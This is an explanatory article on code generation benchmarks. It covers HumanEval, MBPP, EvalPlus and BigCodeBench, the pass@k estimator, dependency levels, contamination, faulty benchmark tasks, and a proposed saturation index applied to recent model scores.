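# Saturation of code generation benchmarks and the move to tasks with custom dependencies

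## What does a code generation benchmark measure?

A code generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare how well language models write programs. Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues counted 273 benchmarks for software work since 2014 in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (2025), about a third of them for code generation. The best known is HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021 with its Codex model. Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one attempt at each. Recent models score close to 100%, so HumanEval no longer shows which of them is better. Benchmark builders have responded with tasks that depend on unfamiliar libraries, whole projects and specially prepared software environments. Whether those tasks measure something new or are merely hard depends partly on what the older ones measured.

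### One task from prompt to score

Task 31 of HumanEval is typical. The prompt in the Hugging Face copy of the dataset consists of the first line of a Python function named `is_prime` and a docstring, which describes the function. The docstring has one sentence (return true for a prime number, false otherwise) and seven examples, including 6 (False), 101 (True) and 1 (False). The model has to write the rest of the function.

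The prompt leaves out two further parts, the reference solution and a list of tests. For `is_prime`, the human-written reference solution rejects numbers below 2 and then tries possible divisors one by one. Each test calls the function with some input and compares the result with the expected one. The tests for `is_prime` repeat the seven examples from the docstring and then use new numbers, starting with 5. They are hidden tests because the model writes its program without seeing the list, though some of the inputs may also appear in the prompt.

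A separate program, the test harness, then runs the model's function against the list of tests. OpenAI's *human eval* harness records one of three outcomes, "passed", "timed out" or "failed", and gives no credit unless the function passes every test. Generated code can damage the computer it runs on, so the harness should run inside a sandbox, an isolated area of the machine. OpenAI disables the line that executes the generated code by default, so that users have to read a warning before enabling it.

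Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced both Codex and HumanEval, printed eight of Codex's answers to this task. Three passed. One of the five failures was an empty placeholder, and the other four had the same bug: they searched for divisors from 2 upward, found none for the number 1, and returned True for it, although the prompt contains that very case. One of the three passing answers is wrong too. It has a special check for 1 and none for 0, so it returns True for 0, which the tests evidently never try. "Correct", in a benchmark, means "passed the tests". (This gap is where EvalPlus comes in, a project that Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, began in order to add many more tests to existing tasks.)

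Running a program is a better way to grade it than comparing its text with a reference solution, because two programs can do the same thing and share hardly a line. Chen and colleagues tried BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures overlapping word sequences, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

### HumanEval and MBPP

HumanEval has 164 such tasks, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues wrote them by hand because Codex had been trained on 54 million public GitHub repositories, which already contained solutions to many published exercises. The tasks require reading comprehension, simple algorithms and simple mathematics, at about the level of an easy job interview. Codex could add 1 to every number in a list nine times out of ten, but it could undo a small cipher that rotates letters in groups of three only about once in 200 attempts.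 In 2021, HumanEval separated models very well. GPT-3, OpenAI's general text model, solved none of the tasks and the freely available GPT-J solved 11.4%, both far below Codex.

A second dataset, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), appeared in the same year in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, a Google Research paper by Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021). It contains 974 short Python problems from crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of the language. Each worker supplied a problem statement (usually one sentence), a solution and three tests. The solutions average 6.8 lines. Some of the statements are vague, such as "count the number of squares in a rectangle", and Austin and colleagues checked and repaired a subset of 426 problems. On 100 problems that occur in both versions, their model's success rate rose from 63% to 79% after the repairs, so flaws in the questions had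 caused a fair share of its apparent failures.

MBPP also differs from HumanEval in that its prompts include all three tests for each problem. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues point out in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language* that a model relies on these tests to get the function's name and arguments right. Because no tests are hidden, a program could in principle pass those three and fail on every other input. Austin and colleagues checked for this and found that most solutions also passed new tests, with occasional exceptions.

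MBPP+, EvalPlus's version of MBPP, adds more tests and keeps only 378 of the problems. It had 399 until 17 April 2024, when EvalPlus removed a batch of broken ones. According to the EvalPlus project page, they were broken because of wrong tests in the original MBPP. After this change and better answer checking, users could expect the same models to score about four percentage points higher.

The first headline result on MBPP was 59.6%, about twice Codex's score on HumanEval. The two scores are hardly comparable, because the tasks were different and the scores were calculated differently. Austin and colleagues counted an MBPP problem as solved if any of 80 attempts passed, while Codex's score was the success rate for a single attempt.

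### One attempt or many

A language model normally picks each next piece of text at random, with likelier pieces coming up more often. If it answers the same prompt ten times, it may write ten different programs, some right and some wrong. The usual score takes account of this. Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k programs sampled from the model passes all tests for a task. To compute it, one generates n programs, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that pass. Then

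pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain nothing but failures. The benchmark's score is the average of pass@k over its tasks.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task and three pass, so n = 10 and c = 3. For a single attempt, pass@1 = 1 − C(7, 1)/C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, which is the share of programs that passed. For five attempts, C(7, 5) = 21 and C(10, 5) = 252, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

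Chen and colleagues show that putting an estimated success rate into the formula 1 − (1−p)ᵏ gives too low a result on average. For example, if the estimate from ten programs is 0.3, the formula puts the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds at 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832. The result is biased because the formula is curved in p, so errors above and below the true p do not cancel. The formula with selections avoids this bias by averaging over all 252 ways to choose five of the ten independent programs, each of which is a fair draw of five. The number of correct programs, c, follows a binomial distribution, and the identity C(n−i, k) · C(n, i) / C(n, k) = C(n−k, i) makes the expected value of the fraction C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) exactly (1−p)ᵏ. The estimator is therefore unbiased for any n, but a larger n makes it less noisy. This matters for comparisons because, as *PythonSaga* (2024)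 notes, most reports give pass@1 but the number of samples behind it varies widely.

Pass@1 measures how often a model succeeds for a user who takes whatever program comes back. Pass@100 assumes that the user can generate a hundred programs and reliably recognise a correct one, using what Chen and colleagues call an "oracle" that knows the tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues also measured the gain without an oracle, using Codex-S, a variant with extra training on correct standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the tasks with one sample and 77.5% with a hundred samples and the tests to choose among them. When the program with the highest average probability under the model was chosen instead, it solved 44.5%. This method therefore picked a correct program for a little more than half of the tasks where the samples included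 one.

The two scores also weight tasks differently. A task that a model solves once in 200 attempts adds almost nothing to pass@1, but it counts for about 0.39 of a solved task in pass@100. Rankings can flip as a result. In the figures that *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) compiled for HumanEval, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 leads the 13-billion-parameter Python version of Meta's Code Llama at pass@1, by 47.0 to 43.3, and trails it at pass@100, by 92.1 to 94.1. (A two-point gap between compiled figures is not much to lean on, as sampling settings also move the scores. Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 from one of their models with little randomness and the best pass@100 with a lot.)

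Drawing this many samples is practical because the functions are short. A full HumanEval run with 200 samples per task produces 32,800 programs, and the example run in OpenAI's instructions tests that many in about 16 minutes. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) argues that the method does not carry over to agents that work through a whole repository in many steps, where each attempt is expensive.

### The ladder of dependencies

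Sampling and testing don't determine what kind of programming a benchmark measures. To write `is_prime`, a programmer needs only the prompt and a bare installation of Python. Much real code needs more. *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of functions from open-source projects, sorts them into six levels by what has to be present before they can run.

| Level in CoderEval | What the function depends on | Examples in Python |
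|---|---|---|
| self-contained | built-in functions and types, no import | `min()`, `print()` |
| slib-runnable | the standard library, which comes with the language | `os`, `sys` |
| plib-runnable | public libraries that anyone can install | `requests` |
| class-runnable | other code in the same class | `self.xxx` |
| file-runnable | other code in the same file | a helper function, a constant |
| project-runnable | code in other files of the project | a shared `utils` module |

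A function belongs to the highest level it depends on, and may also use anything from lower levels. Yu and colleagues call functions on the first two levels standalone. A task on either level is self-contained, in a slightly wider sense than theirs, because the language and its standard library are enough to solve it. All HumanEval tasks are on these two levels, but over 70% of functions in the 100 most popular Java projects and the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub are on higher levels. *DevEval* (2024) gives a similar figure, 73.8%, for 500 projects. These function counts don't directly measure how hard the functions are to write or how much of a programmer's time they take, but they do show that the levels HumanEval covers account for a minority of functions in these projects.

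A small made-up task, finding a median, shows what changes on the way up. On the lowest level it might look like this:

```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of a non-empty list of numbers."""
    s = sorted(values)
    m = len(s) // 2
    return s[m] if len(s) % 2 else (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

The difficulty, such as it is, lies in the logic: sort first, and treat lists of even length separately. With a public library, here the data analysis package pandas, the logic disappears into a call:

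```python
import pandas as pd

def median(path):
    """Return the median of the 'temperature' column of a CSV file."""
    return pd.read_csv(path)["temperature"].median()
```

Now the model has to know that `read_csv` exists, what it returns, and what `median` does with missing values. Pandas is popular, so the training data of any large model will contain plenty of examples. Inside a project, that help is gone:

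```python
import statistics
from weather.archive import load_readings
from weather.quality import is_valid

def median(station_id):
    """Return the median of a station's valid readings, in Celsius."""
    return statistics.median(
        r.celsius for r in load_readings(station_id) if is_valid(r))
```

Any competent programmer could write this function, but to do it reliably they would first have to look at the two `weather` files. They need to know whether `load_readings` returns objects or plain numbers, and whether the project marks a faulty reading with a flag or with a value like −999. Functions like `load_readings` are custom dependencies. A solution must call them, but the model is unlikely to know them from training because they belong to one project or exist only for the benchmark. They also make testing harder, because a solution runs only in the right environment, and somebody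 has to set up that software, files and data before running the first test.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition, and a broad one seems sensible because tasks can enter the training data in many ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists scraped copies of the benchmark's files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the problems, question-and-answer sets for fine-tuning, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher score. Paraphrases and translations count as well. A model that has met a solution can repeat it instead of working it out, and the tests pass either way. Writing the tasks by hand protected HumanEval only until OpenAI published them. Koohestani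 and colleagues found an error in task 47, whose docstring gives 15 as the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20, when the median is 8. In December 2023 ChatGPT also answered 15. That is a strange number to reach by accident, since the mean of the list is about 172 and forgetting to sort it would give 503, but one such case cannot show how much of any score comes from memory.

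## How did EvalPlus and BigCodeBench raise the difficulty, and what happened to the scores?

EvalPlus and BigCodeBench are two attempts to keep short Python tasks useful as benchmarks after models became good at them. EvalPlus keeps the HumanEval and MBPP tasks but marks answers more strictly, while BigCodeBench has new tasks that require calls to public libraries. The best models have since climbed back above 90% on HumanEval+, the EvalPlus version of HumanEval. They still fail about two in three tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard, a subset of 148 tasks, many because of vague prompts and overly strict tests.

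### How EvalPlus catches wrong programs

Task 58 of HumanEval asks for the sorted unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT answered with this function (slightly shortened here):

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The code passes all of HumanEval's tests for the task, but it is wrong. It sorts the list, then converts it to a set and back, and Python sets have no fixed order. The order often comes out right by luck, because the standard Python interpreter arranges a small set of small positive integers by their remainder after division by 8, so 2 and 3 stay in sequence. When Liu and colleagues passed [6, 8, 1] as both arguments, the function returned [8, 1, 6], because 8 leaves a remainder of 0.

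EvalPlus finds such inputs automatically. It first shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and asks for new inputs that are difficult, complex or at the edge of what the task allows. Three prompts produce about 30 seed inputs per task. A language model is useful for this step because some tasks accept only inputs with a certain structure, such as palindromes, which a random generator would rarely produce. But a language model is too slow and expensive to generate large numbers of tests.

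The other inputs therefore come from type-aware mutation, which makes small changes suited to the data type. It increases or decreases a number by 1, removes or repeats part of a string, and inserts, removes or alters items in a list. For example, it could turn [6, 8, 1] into [6, 8, 2] or [6, 8, 8, 1]. Each valid result joins the pool of seeds, so changes can build up over many rounds. Liu and colleagues aimed to generate 1,000 more inputs per task this way, with a time limit of one hour.

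Some of the new inputs are invalid. If a task asks for the n-th prime number, n = −3 has no right answer, and two correct programs may handle it differently. For 83 of the 164 tasks, Liu and colleagues wrote input contracts, which are short checks such as `assert n > 0`. EvalPlus discards every input that violates one.

EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the model's program on each input and fails the model if the outputs differ, so nobody has to work out the expected outputs by hand. This works only if the reference solution is right, and 18 of HumanEval's (11%) had defects. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The solution to task 124, which checks dates, rejected the 31st of every month because its author had left out a pair of brackets in the rule for months with 30 days. None of the original tests exposed the mistake.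 Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions, but the new tests also had errors, and a later release of EvalPlus corrected contracts or inputs for twelve HumanEval tasks.

The result is an average of 764.1 tests per task, up from 9.6. (Chen and colleagues' figure of 7.7 is lower. Liu and colleagues' count includes four tasks that check over 100 random inputs each, and without those the average is 7.3.) Running so many tests takes time, so EvalPlus can also pick out a small set that does nearly the same work. It repeatedly adds the test that covers most of what is still missing, by three criteria:

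- **branch coverage:** the small set has to send the reference solution down every branch that the full set does;
- **mutants:** it has to catch the same artificial bugs, such as a "<" in place of a "≤";
- **other models' mistakes:** it has to catch the same wrong programs from models other than the one under test.

This leaves 16.1 tests per task. GPT-4 scored 88.4% with the original tests and 76.2% with the full new set. Tests chosen only for branch coverage lowered its score to 86.0%, a fifth of the full drop, so good branch coverage is weak evidence that a set of tests is thorough. Tests chosen only to catch mutants lowered the score to 82.9%, and tests chosen only to catch other models' mistakes lowered it to 78.7%.

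### What stricter marking did to the scores

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and almost all of them scored lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval. The largest relative drops were 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 63.4% when it gave one deterministic answer per task.

The ranking of models changed as well. Two open models built on Meta's Code Llama, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored 73.2% and 71.3% on HumanEval, no better than ChatGPT. On HumanEval+ they scored 64.6% and 67.1%, both higher than ChatGPT. However, WizardCoder's lead is only two tasks out of 164, and it disappears when the models sample their answers at random. WizardCoder's pass@1 on HumanEval+ is then 54.5%, against 62.5% for ChatGPT. With random sampling, Phind leads ChatGPT on both HumanEval and HumanEval+, so the added tests don't change their order. The evidence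 that HumanEval misranked models is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it inflated their scores.

EvalPlus kept the same tasks but tested solutions more thoroughly. A model only had to handle edge cases such as empty lists and negative numbers more carefully to regain the lost points, and later models did. By late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored 86.0% on HumanEval+ in *ExecRepoBench* (2024), and *LLMs4All* (2025) reports 89.0% for OpenAI's o1. Gemini 3 Pro has the best score in a large comparison from March 2026, at 94.5%. The best scores on MBPP+, which has 35 times as many tests as MBPP, rose by a similar amount, from 74.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *ExecRepoBench* to 83.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 comparison.

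### Tasks that need libraries

BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks that draw on 139 libraries in seven domains, according to *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026). The tasks include plotting monthly sales for several products, forecasting sales with a regression, and converting a folder of files to CSV. Most of them belong at the public-library level of CoderEval's dependency scale. The model needs to know many library functions and combine them correctly, but it could have learned all of those functions in training.

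The programs in BigCodeBench-Hard are longer than HumanEval's, though not very long. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) reports that reference solutions average 11.9 function calls and 15.9 lines on BigCodeBench-Hard, against 3.1 calls and 6.3 lines on HumanEval.

*Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) describes the two kinds of prompt that come with each task. The "complete" prompt has a detailed docstring with parameter types and usage examples. The "instruct" prompt is a shorter request of the kind a user might type. In the leaderboard figures that *Conv-to-Bench* (2026) reproduces, Gemini 2.0 Flash solves 33.8% of the Hard tasks with complete prompts and 23.6% with instruct prompts. Both kinds of prompt use the same tests, which average 5.6 per task and have about 99% branch coverage.

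Early scores on BigCodeBench were low. With instruct prompts, CodeLlama-7B solved 21.9% of the full set and 3.4% of the Hard subset. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a newer model of the same size, solved 41.0% and 18.2%, according to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024).

### Are both benchmarks saturated?

People often call EvalPlus and BigCodeBench saturated, which would mean that the top models have almost equal scores, close to the maximum. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares IQuest-Coder-V1 with dozens of other models on both benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by five recent models and by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, from 2024. The last column is for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming contest problems.

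| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 86.6 | 77.8 | 48.0 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Instruct | 90.2 | 77.8 | 54.2 | 33.1 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0 | 72.2 | 46.8 | 29.1 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.5 | 64.8 | 47.1 | 25.0 | 91.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3 | 82.3 | 51.4 | 29.1 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.3 | 83.9 | 53.3 | 35.1 | 87.1 |

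OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, which may well score higher.

On HumanEval+, Gemini 3 Pro solved 155 of the 164 tasks, and the two Claude models solved 153 each. That two-task gap doesn't show which model is better, because changing the wording of the prompt can have a larger effect. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) covers five OpenAI models and 27 prompts that differ in output format, persona and urgency. GPT-4.1's score on HumanEval+ ranged from 84.8% to 90.9%, and o3-mini's from 59.8% to 91.5%.

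MBPP+ is harder to judge because the leading scores, though close together, are in the low eighties, and some of the others look wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.8%, below Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's 72.2%, although Gemini solved every HumanEval task under the original tests. Its low MBPP+ score seems more likely to come from a fault in the set-up, for example in how the harness extracted Gemini's code, than from an inability to write seven-line functions.

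BigCodeBench isn't saturated in this sense, because the best scores are 54.2% on the full set and 35.1% on the Hard subset. It still separates weaker models. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports scores from 6.5% to 23.8% for four open models with seven to eight billion parameters. But it has become less sensitive to differences among stronger models. Claude Opus 4.5 beats Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by 60 percentage points on LiveCodeBench but by only five on the full BigCodeBench. This is closer to stagnation, where scores stop separating the best models while still far from the maximum.

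Reasoning doesn't seem to help either. Yang and colleagues tested six pairs of models in which one version is trained to reason at length before answering. All six reasoning versions scored 12 to 33 points higher than their counterparts on LiveCodeBench, but five of them scored two to four points lower on BigCodeBench-Hard. Long reasoning helps more with contest problems than with library calls, which would explain a smaller gain on BigCodeBench-Hard but not a loss.

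Small differences on the Hard subset are unreliable. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scores 13.5% in Yang and colleagues' table, 18.2% in its developers' report and 20.3% on the official leaderboard. The highest and lowest of these scores are ten tasks apart, a wider gap than the nine tasks between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Yang and colleagues report 6.1%, while Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured 24.3%.

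### Six models on the same tasks

Sharifloo and colleagues examined whether the scores were low because tasks with many libraries are hard. They ran six models on four benchmarks and then read the failures one by one. Each model had one attempt at each of 865 tasks, with instruct prompts for BigCodeBench-Hard. The table shows how many tasks each model failed.

| Model | HumanEval (164 tasks) | BigCodeBench-Hard (148) | LiveCodeBench (175) | MBPP (378) |
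|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 109 | 54 | 11 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7 | 102 | 73 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 107 | 76 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 107 | 85 | 14 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 28 | 114 | 110 | 23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32 | 101 | 100 | 32 |
| Failed by all six | 1 | 76 | 35 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 solved nearly all of HumanEval but failed 74% of BigCodeBench-Hard. Llama-3.3-70B was the weakest of the six models on HumanEval and the strongest on BigCodeBench-Hard, but its lead over Claude there is only eight tasks, too few to call it the better model for library work. The narrow spread among all six on the Hard subset is more notable. They failed between 101 and 114 tasks there, compared with 2 to 32 on HumanEval. All six failed the same 76 Hard tasks and solved the same 14, so their results differed on only 58.

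Sharifloo and colleagues then checked whether the models failed where the reference solution was complicated. They measured its length, branching, nesting, function calls, data structures and recursion. On LiveCodeBench, the models failed more often on tasks with more complex solutions, and single measures explained up to 32% of the variation. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the best measures explained about 15%, and the link was not statistically significant. LiveCodeBench's solutions are nearly twice as long as those in the Hard subset and have about twice as much branching, yet Claude failed only 31% of LiveCodeBench's tasks. Many of the failures on BigCodeBench-Hard must therefore have a cause other than complicated code.

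The researchers inspected the 114 tasks that no model had solved, 76 of them from BigCodeBench-Hard, and found four patterns. A task could show more than one.

- **Flawed or incomplete algorithms** appeared in 35 of the 76 Hard tasks. In the sales forecast, for example, the models set up the regression correctly but made no provision for trends that rise and fall.
- **Formatting mistakes** appeared in 32. The method was right, but the output did not have the exact form that the tests required.
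- **Mishandled edge cases** appeared in 27. When asked to convert the files in a folder, all six models ignored the subfolders.
- **Confusion with another problem** appeared in 24. The only HumanEval task that all six failed is of this type. It asks whether a string of square brackets contains a nested pair, and the models treated it as the familiar exercise of checking that brackets balance.

These labels attribute the failures to the model, which isn't always fair. Sharifloo and colleagues say that many failures on BigCodeBench-Hard come from prompts that leave out details the tests require, though they don't say how many. If the prompt for a CSV file gives no column names, the model has to make some up, and its code passes only if they happen to match the ones in the tests. Even the subfolders could be open to interpretation, depending on how the request is worded.

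Llama's good result has a similar explanation. Sharifloo and colleagues looked at tasks that only Llama had solved and found that it often took the prompt literally where stronger models followed good practice. In a task that involved going through the IP addresses of a network, Claude skipped the first and last addresses, which are reserved for special purposes, as an experienced programmer would. Llama went through all of them, as the prompt said, and passed. The thinking versions may have done worse for the same reason, since longer reasoning gives a model more chances to add sensible assumptions that conflict with the tests.

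### How much of the difficulty comes from faulty tasks?

Estimates of the number of faulty tasks in BigCodeBench vary widely. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) first removed 26 of the 1,140 tasks because their reference solutions failed the tests. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) flagged 646 tasks, or 57%, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They study debates in which one model defends a program and another criticises it, and faulty tests had distorted their earlier results on the benchmark.

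Their review found 1,231 problems. In 552 cases the task was ambiguous, in 358 a test was faulty, and in 243 the tests were so weak that a trivial program could pass. One task is to produce a series of dates that includes both the start and end dates, but the test for 1 to 10 January requires nine dates instead of ten. Another is to clean up the names of three files, but the test requires all three to be named "txt", which is impossible in a single folder.

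The 57% figure is rough because the reviewing was done mostly by language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only five of its judgements were compared with those of a stronger model. The review did, however, find nine of ten problems that users had already reported publicly. Not every flaw makes the benchmark harder, since the 243 cases of weak tests raise scores. These weak tests occur despite 99% branch coverage, which is consistent with what EvalPlus showed about coverage.

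Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested how much the missing details matter by giving five small models the Hard tasks with and without the tests in the prompt. With the tests visible, pass@1 roughly doubled, for example from 24.3% to 50.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and from 23.6% to 54.7% for Microsoft's Phi-4. Telling the models not to use the tests made little difference. A model that sees the tests could copy the expected answers, so this increase alone proves little. But when the prompt contained only about half of the tests, Qwen still reached 41.2% and Phi-4 42.6%, even though a program had to pass the hidden half too to count as correct. Much of the gain therefore came from information that also applied to the hidden tests, such as what form the output should take. Even with every test visible, the models still failed about half of the tasks.

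Repeated attempts point in the same direction. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times each on BigCodeBench and other benchmarks. The best single model solved 35.8% of the BigCodeBench tasks, compared with 97.4% of the Python tasks in HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of HumanEval. They estimate that always picking the most suitable model for each task in advance would give 49.1%. Taking one answer from every model and counting the task as solved if any of them passes gives 66.7%, and with ten answers from each it is 77.5%. If the models simply had different strengths, picking the right one in advance should capture most of the gain. Instead a lot depends on the individual attempt, as one would expect when a program has to guess what the tests want. (Ordinary randomness in a model's answers would also contribute, so the figures can't show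 how much is guessing.)

In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family had 50 attempts at each BigCodeBench task. The smallest, with three billion parameters, solved 75.6% of the tasks at least once, and the share stayed within a range of 1.5 points for models up to 32 billion. A model ten times as large should have solved many more of the remaining tasks if they were merely difficult. Either these tasks are close to impossible as written, or all the models lack the same knowledge, which is conceivable because they belong to one family.

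Elasky and colleagues have since repaired 768 tasks and excluded four, keeping the difficulty the same as far as they could. If the best models score around 90% on the repaired version, they had already largely mastered BigCodeBench's library tasks and faulty tasks had lowered their scores, but if they stay near 50%, the tasks are still hard. The debate experiments don't show which is true because they use contest problems and visual puzzles.

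## How can one tell that a benchmark is saturated?

The top scores are close together on both HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench-Hard, but only those on HumanEval+ are near the ceiling, so HumanEval+ looks saturated and BigCodeBench-Hard looks stagnant. Because people can dispute judgements made by eye, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposed a formula, the saturation index, and applied it to 60 language model benchmarks. Nearly half came out as saturated. The index is useful for ranking benchmarks, but its numerical value depends heavily on one parameter and on which models one compares.

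### Human level, saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues reject human-level performance as a criterion for saturation, because human scores are often missing or measured inconsistently, and because comparing models with people doesn't show whether the models differ from each other. For example, if a good programmer solves 85% of the tasks, models that solve 88% and 97% are both above human level, but the benchmark may still distinguish between them.

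Akhtar and colleagues suggest that stagnation may occur because the models are equally good for now, because the evaluation is too noisy, or because flaws in the benchmark hold every model back. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model appears. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, as an example in their conference slides.

The ceiling is hard to know. It can be below 100%, since a correct program fails a task whose tests are wrong. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition, whether it scores 99% or 35%. Their index therefore measures only how close together the top scores are, and one has to judge separately whether those scores are near the true ceiling.

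### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the gap that chance alone might produce. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, as fractions, and n is the number of tasks, then

m = n^0.5

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap. Each task counts as a toss of a biased coin that comes up "solved" with probability s, so its variance is s(1 − s). Averaging over m tasks divides this variance by m, and the variances of the two models add. S is 1 if the five models have the same score and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

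The odd step is the first one, which replaces the number of tasks with its square root. Suppose that on a benchmark of 164 tasks, the size of HumanEval, the best model scores 97% and the fifth 94.5% (these scores are illustrative). Then

m = √164 = 12.8

SE = √( (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.945 × 0.055) / 12.8 ) = 0.080

R = 0.025 / 0.080 = 0.31

S = exp(−0.31²) = 0.91

Using all 164 tasks instead of 12.8 reduces the standard error to 0.022, raises R to 1.12, and lowers S to 0.28. The same scores then indicate low rather than very high saturation.

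Real benchmarks show the same effect. The top five models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues give it an S of 0.92, but with the full test size it would be 0.14. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, is less sensitive. Its top five models are about one point apart at around 79%, and its S is 0.99 with the square root and 0.70 without. (At 79%, Akhtar and colleagues regard this as stagnation.)

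The standard error is calculated with the square root of the number of questions because the benchmarks studied range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever look saturated. The square root is a practical compromise with no statistical derivation, and it makes the standard error far too large as an estimate of chance variation. For 164 tasks, the standard error is 3.6 times the usual value.

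This makes S misleading when read as a significance test. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as statistically indistinguishable if their gap is at most 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to any S above about 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, has an S of 0.22, and they describe it as still separating models well. But R, the gap in standard errors, is only 1.23, so the models are indistinguishable by their rule, despite a gap of 11.4 percentage points. With the usual standard error, the gap would be nearly nine standard errors.

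The ranking of benchmarks is more stable than the values. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root of the size to the full size, the rankings correlated at 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48% stayed in the same category.

### Why the choice of models matters

In 2025, Sharifloo and colleagues published failure counts for six models, which are enough to calculate the index for two of the benchmarks discussed so far. The table uses the five best models on each benchmark.

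| | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 164 | 148 |
| Best model | Claude Sonnet 4, 98.8% | Llama-3.3-70B, 31.8% |
| Fifth model | Mistral-3.2-24B, 82.9% | Claude Sonnet 4, 26.4% |
| m | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| SE | 0.110 | 0.184 |
| R | 1.45 | 0.29 |
| S | 0.12 | 0.92 |

By this measure, the easy benchmark separates these models much better than the hard one does. On BigCodeBench-Hard, an S of 0.92 with a best score of 32% points to stagnation, unless the ceiling is itself close to 32%. That seems unlikely, because the six models between them solved 72 of the 148 tasks (49%), though some of those solutions may have relied on lucky guesses about what the tests checked.

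HumanEval's low S was computed on a mixed group, ranging from a leading commercial model to a fairly small open one, and doesn't show that the benchmark is still a good test for the best models. With only the top three models, S rises from 0.12 to 0.47. The five recent models in the March 2026 comparison score between 90.0% and 94.5% on the stricter HumanEval+, which gives an S of 0.83. The same five have an S of 0.74 on BigCodeBench-Hard, so the order of the two benchmarks is reversed. HumanEval may still help someone choose between a large and a small model, but a company comparing two flagship models will learn very little from it.

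Other researchers use simpler rules. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) treats scores above 90% as saturation, but also defines it as a standard deviation close to zero among models from the same period. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) leaves out benchmarks on which the best model is less than 0.05 ahead of the median model, after normalizing the scores. For Sharifloo and colleagues' six models, with scores as fractions of 1, the rules disagree:

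| Rule | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best score above 0.90 | 0.99, saturated | 0.32, not saturated |
| Best model less than 0.05 ahead of the median | 0.11, not saturated | 0.04, saturated |
| Standard deviation close to zero | 0.07, no fixed limit | 0.03, no fixed limit |

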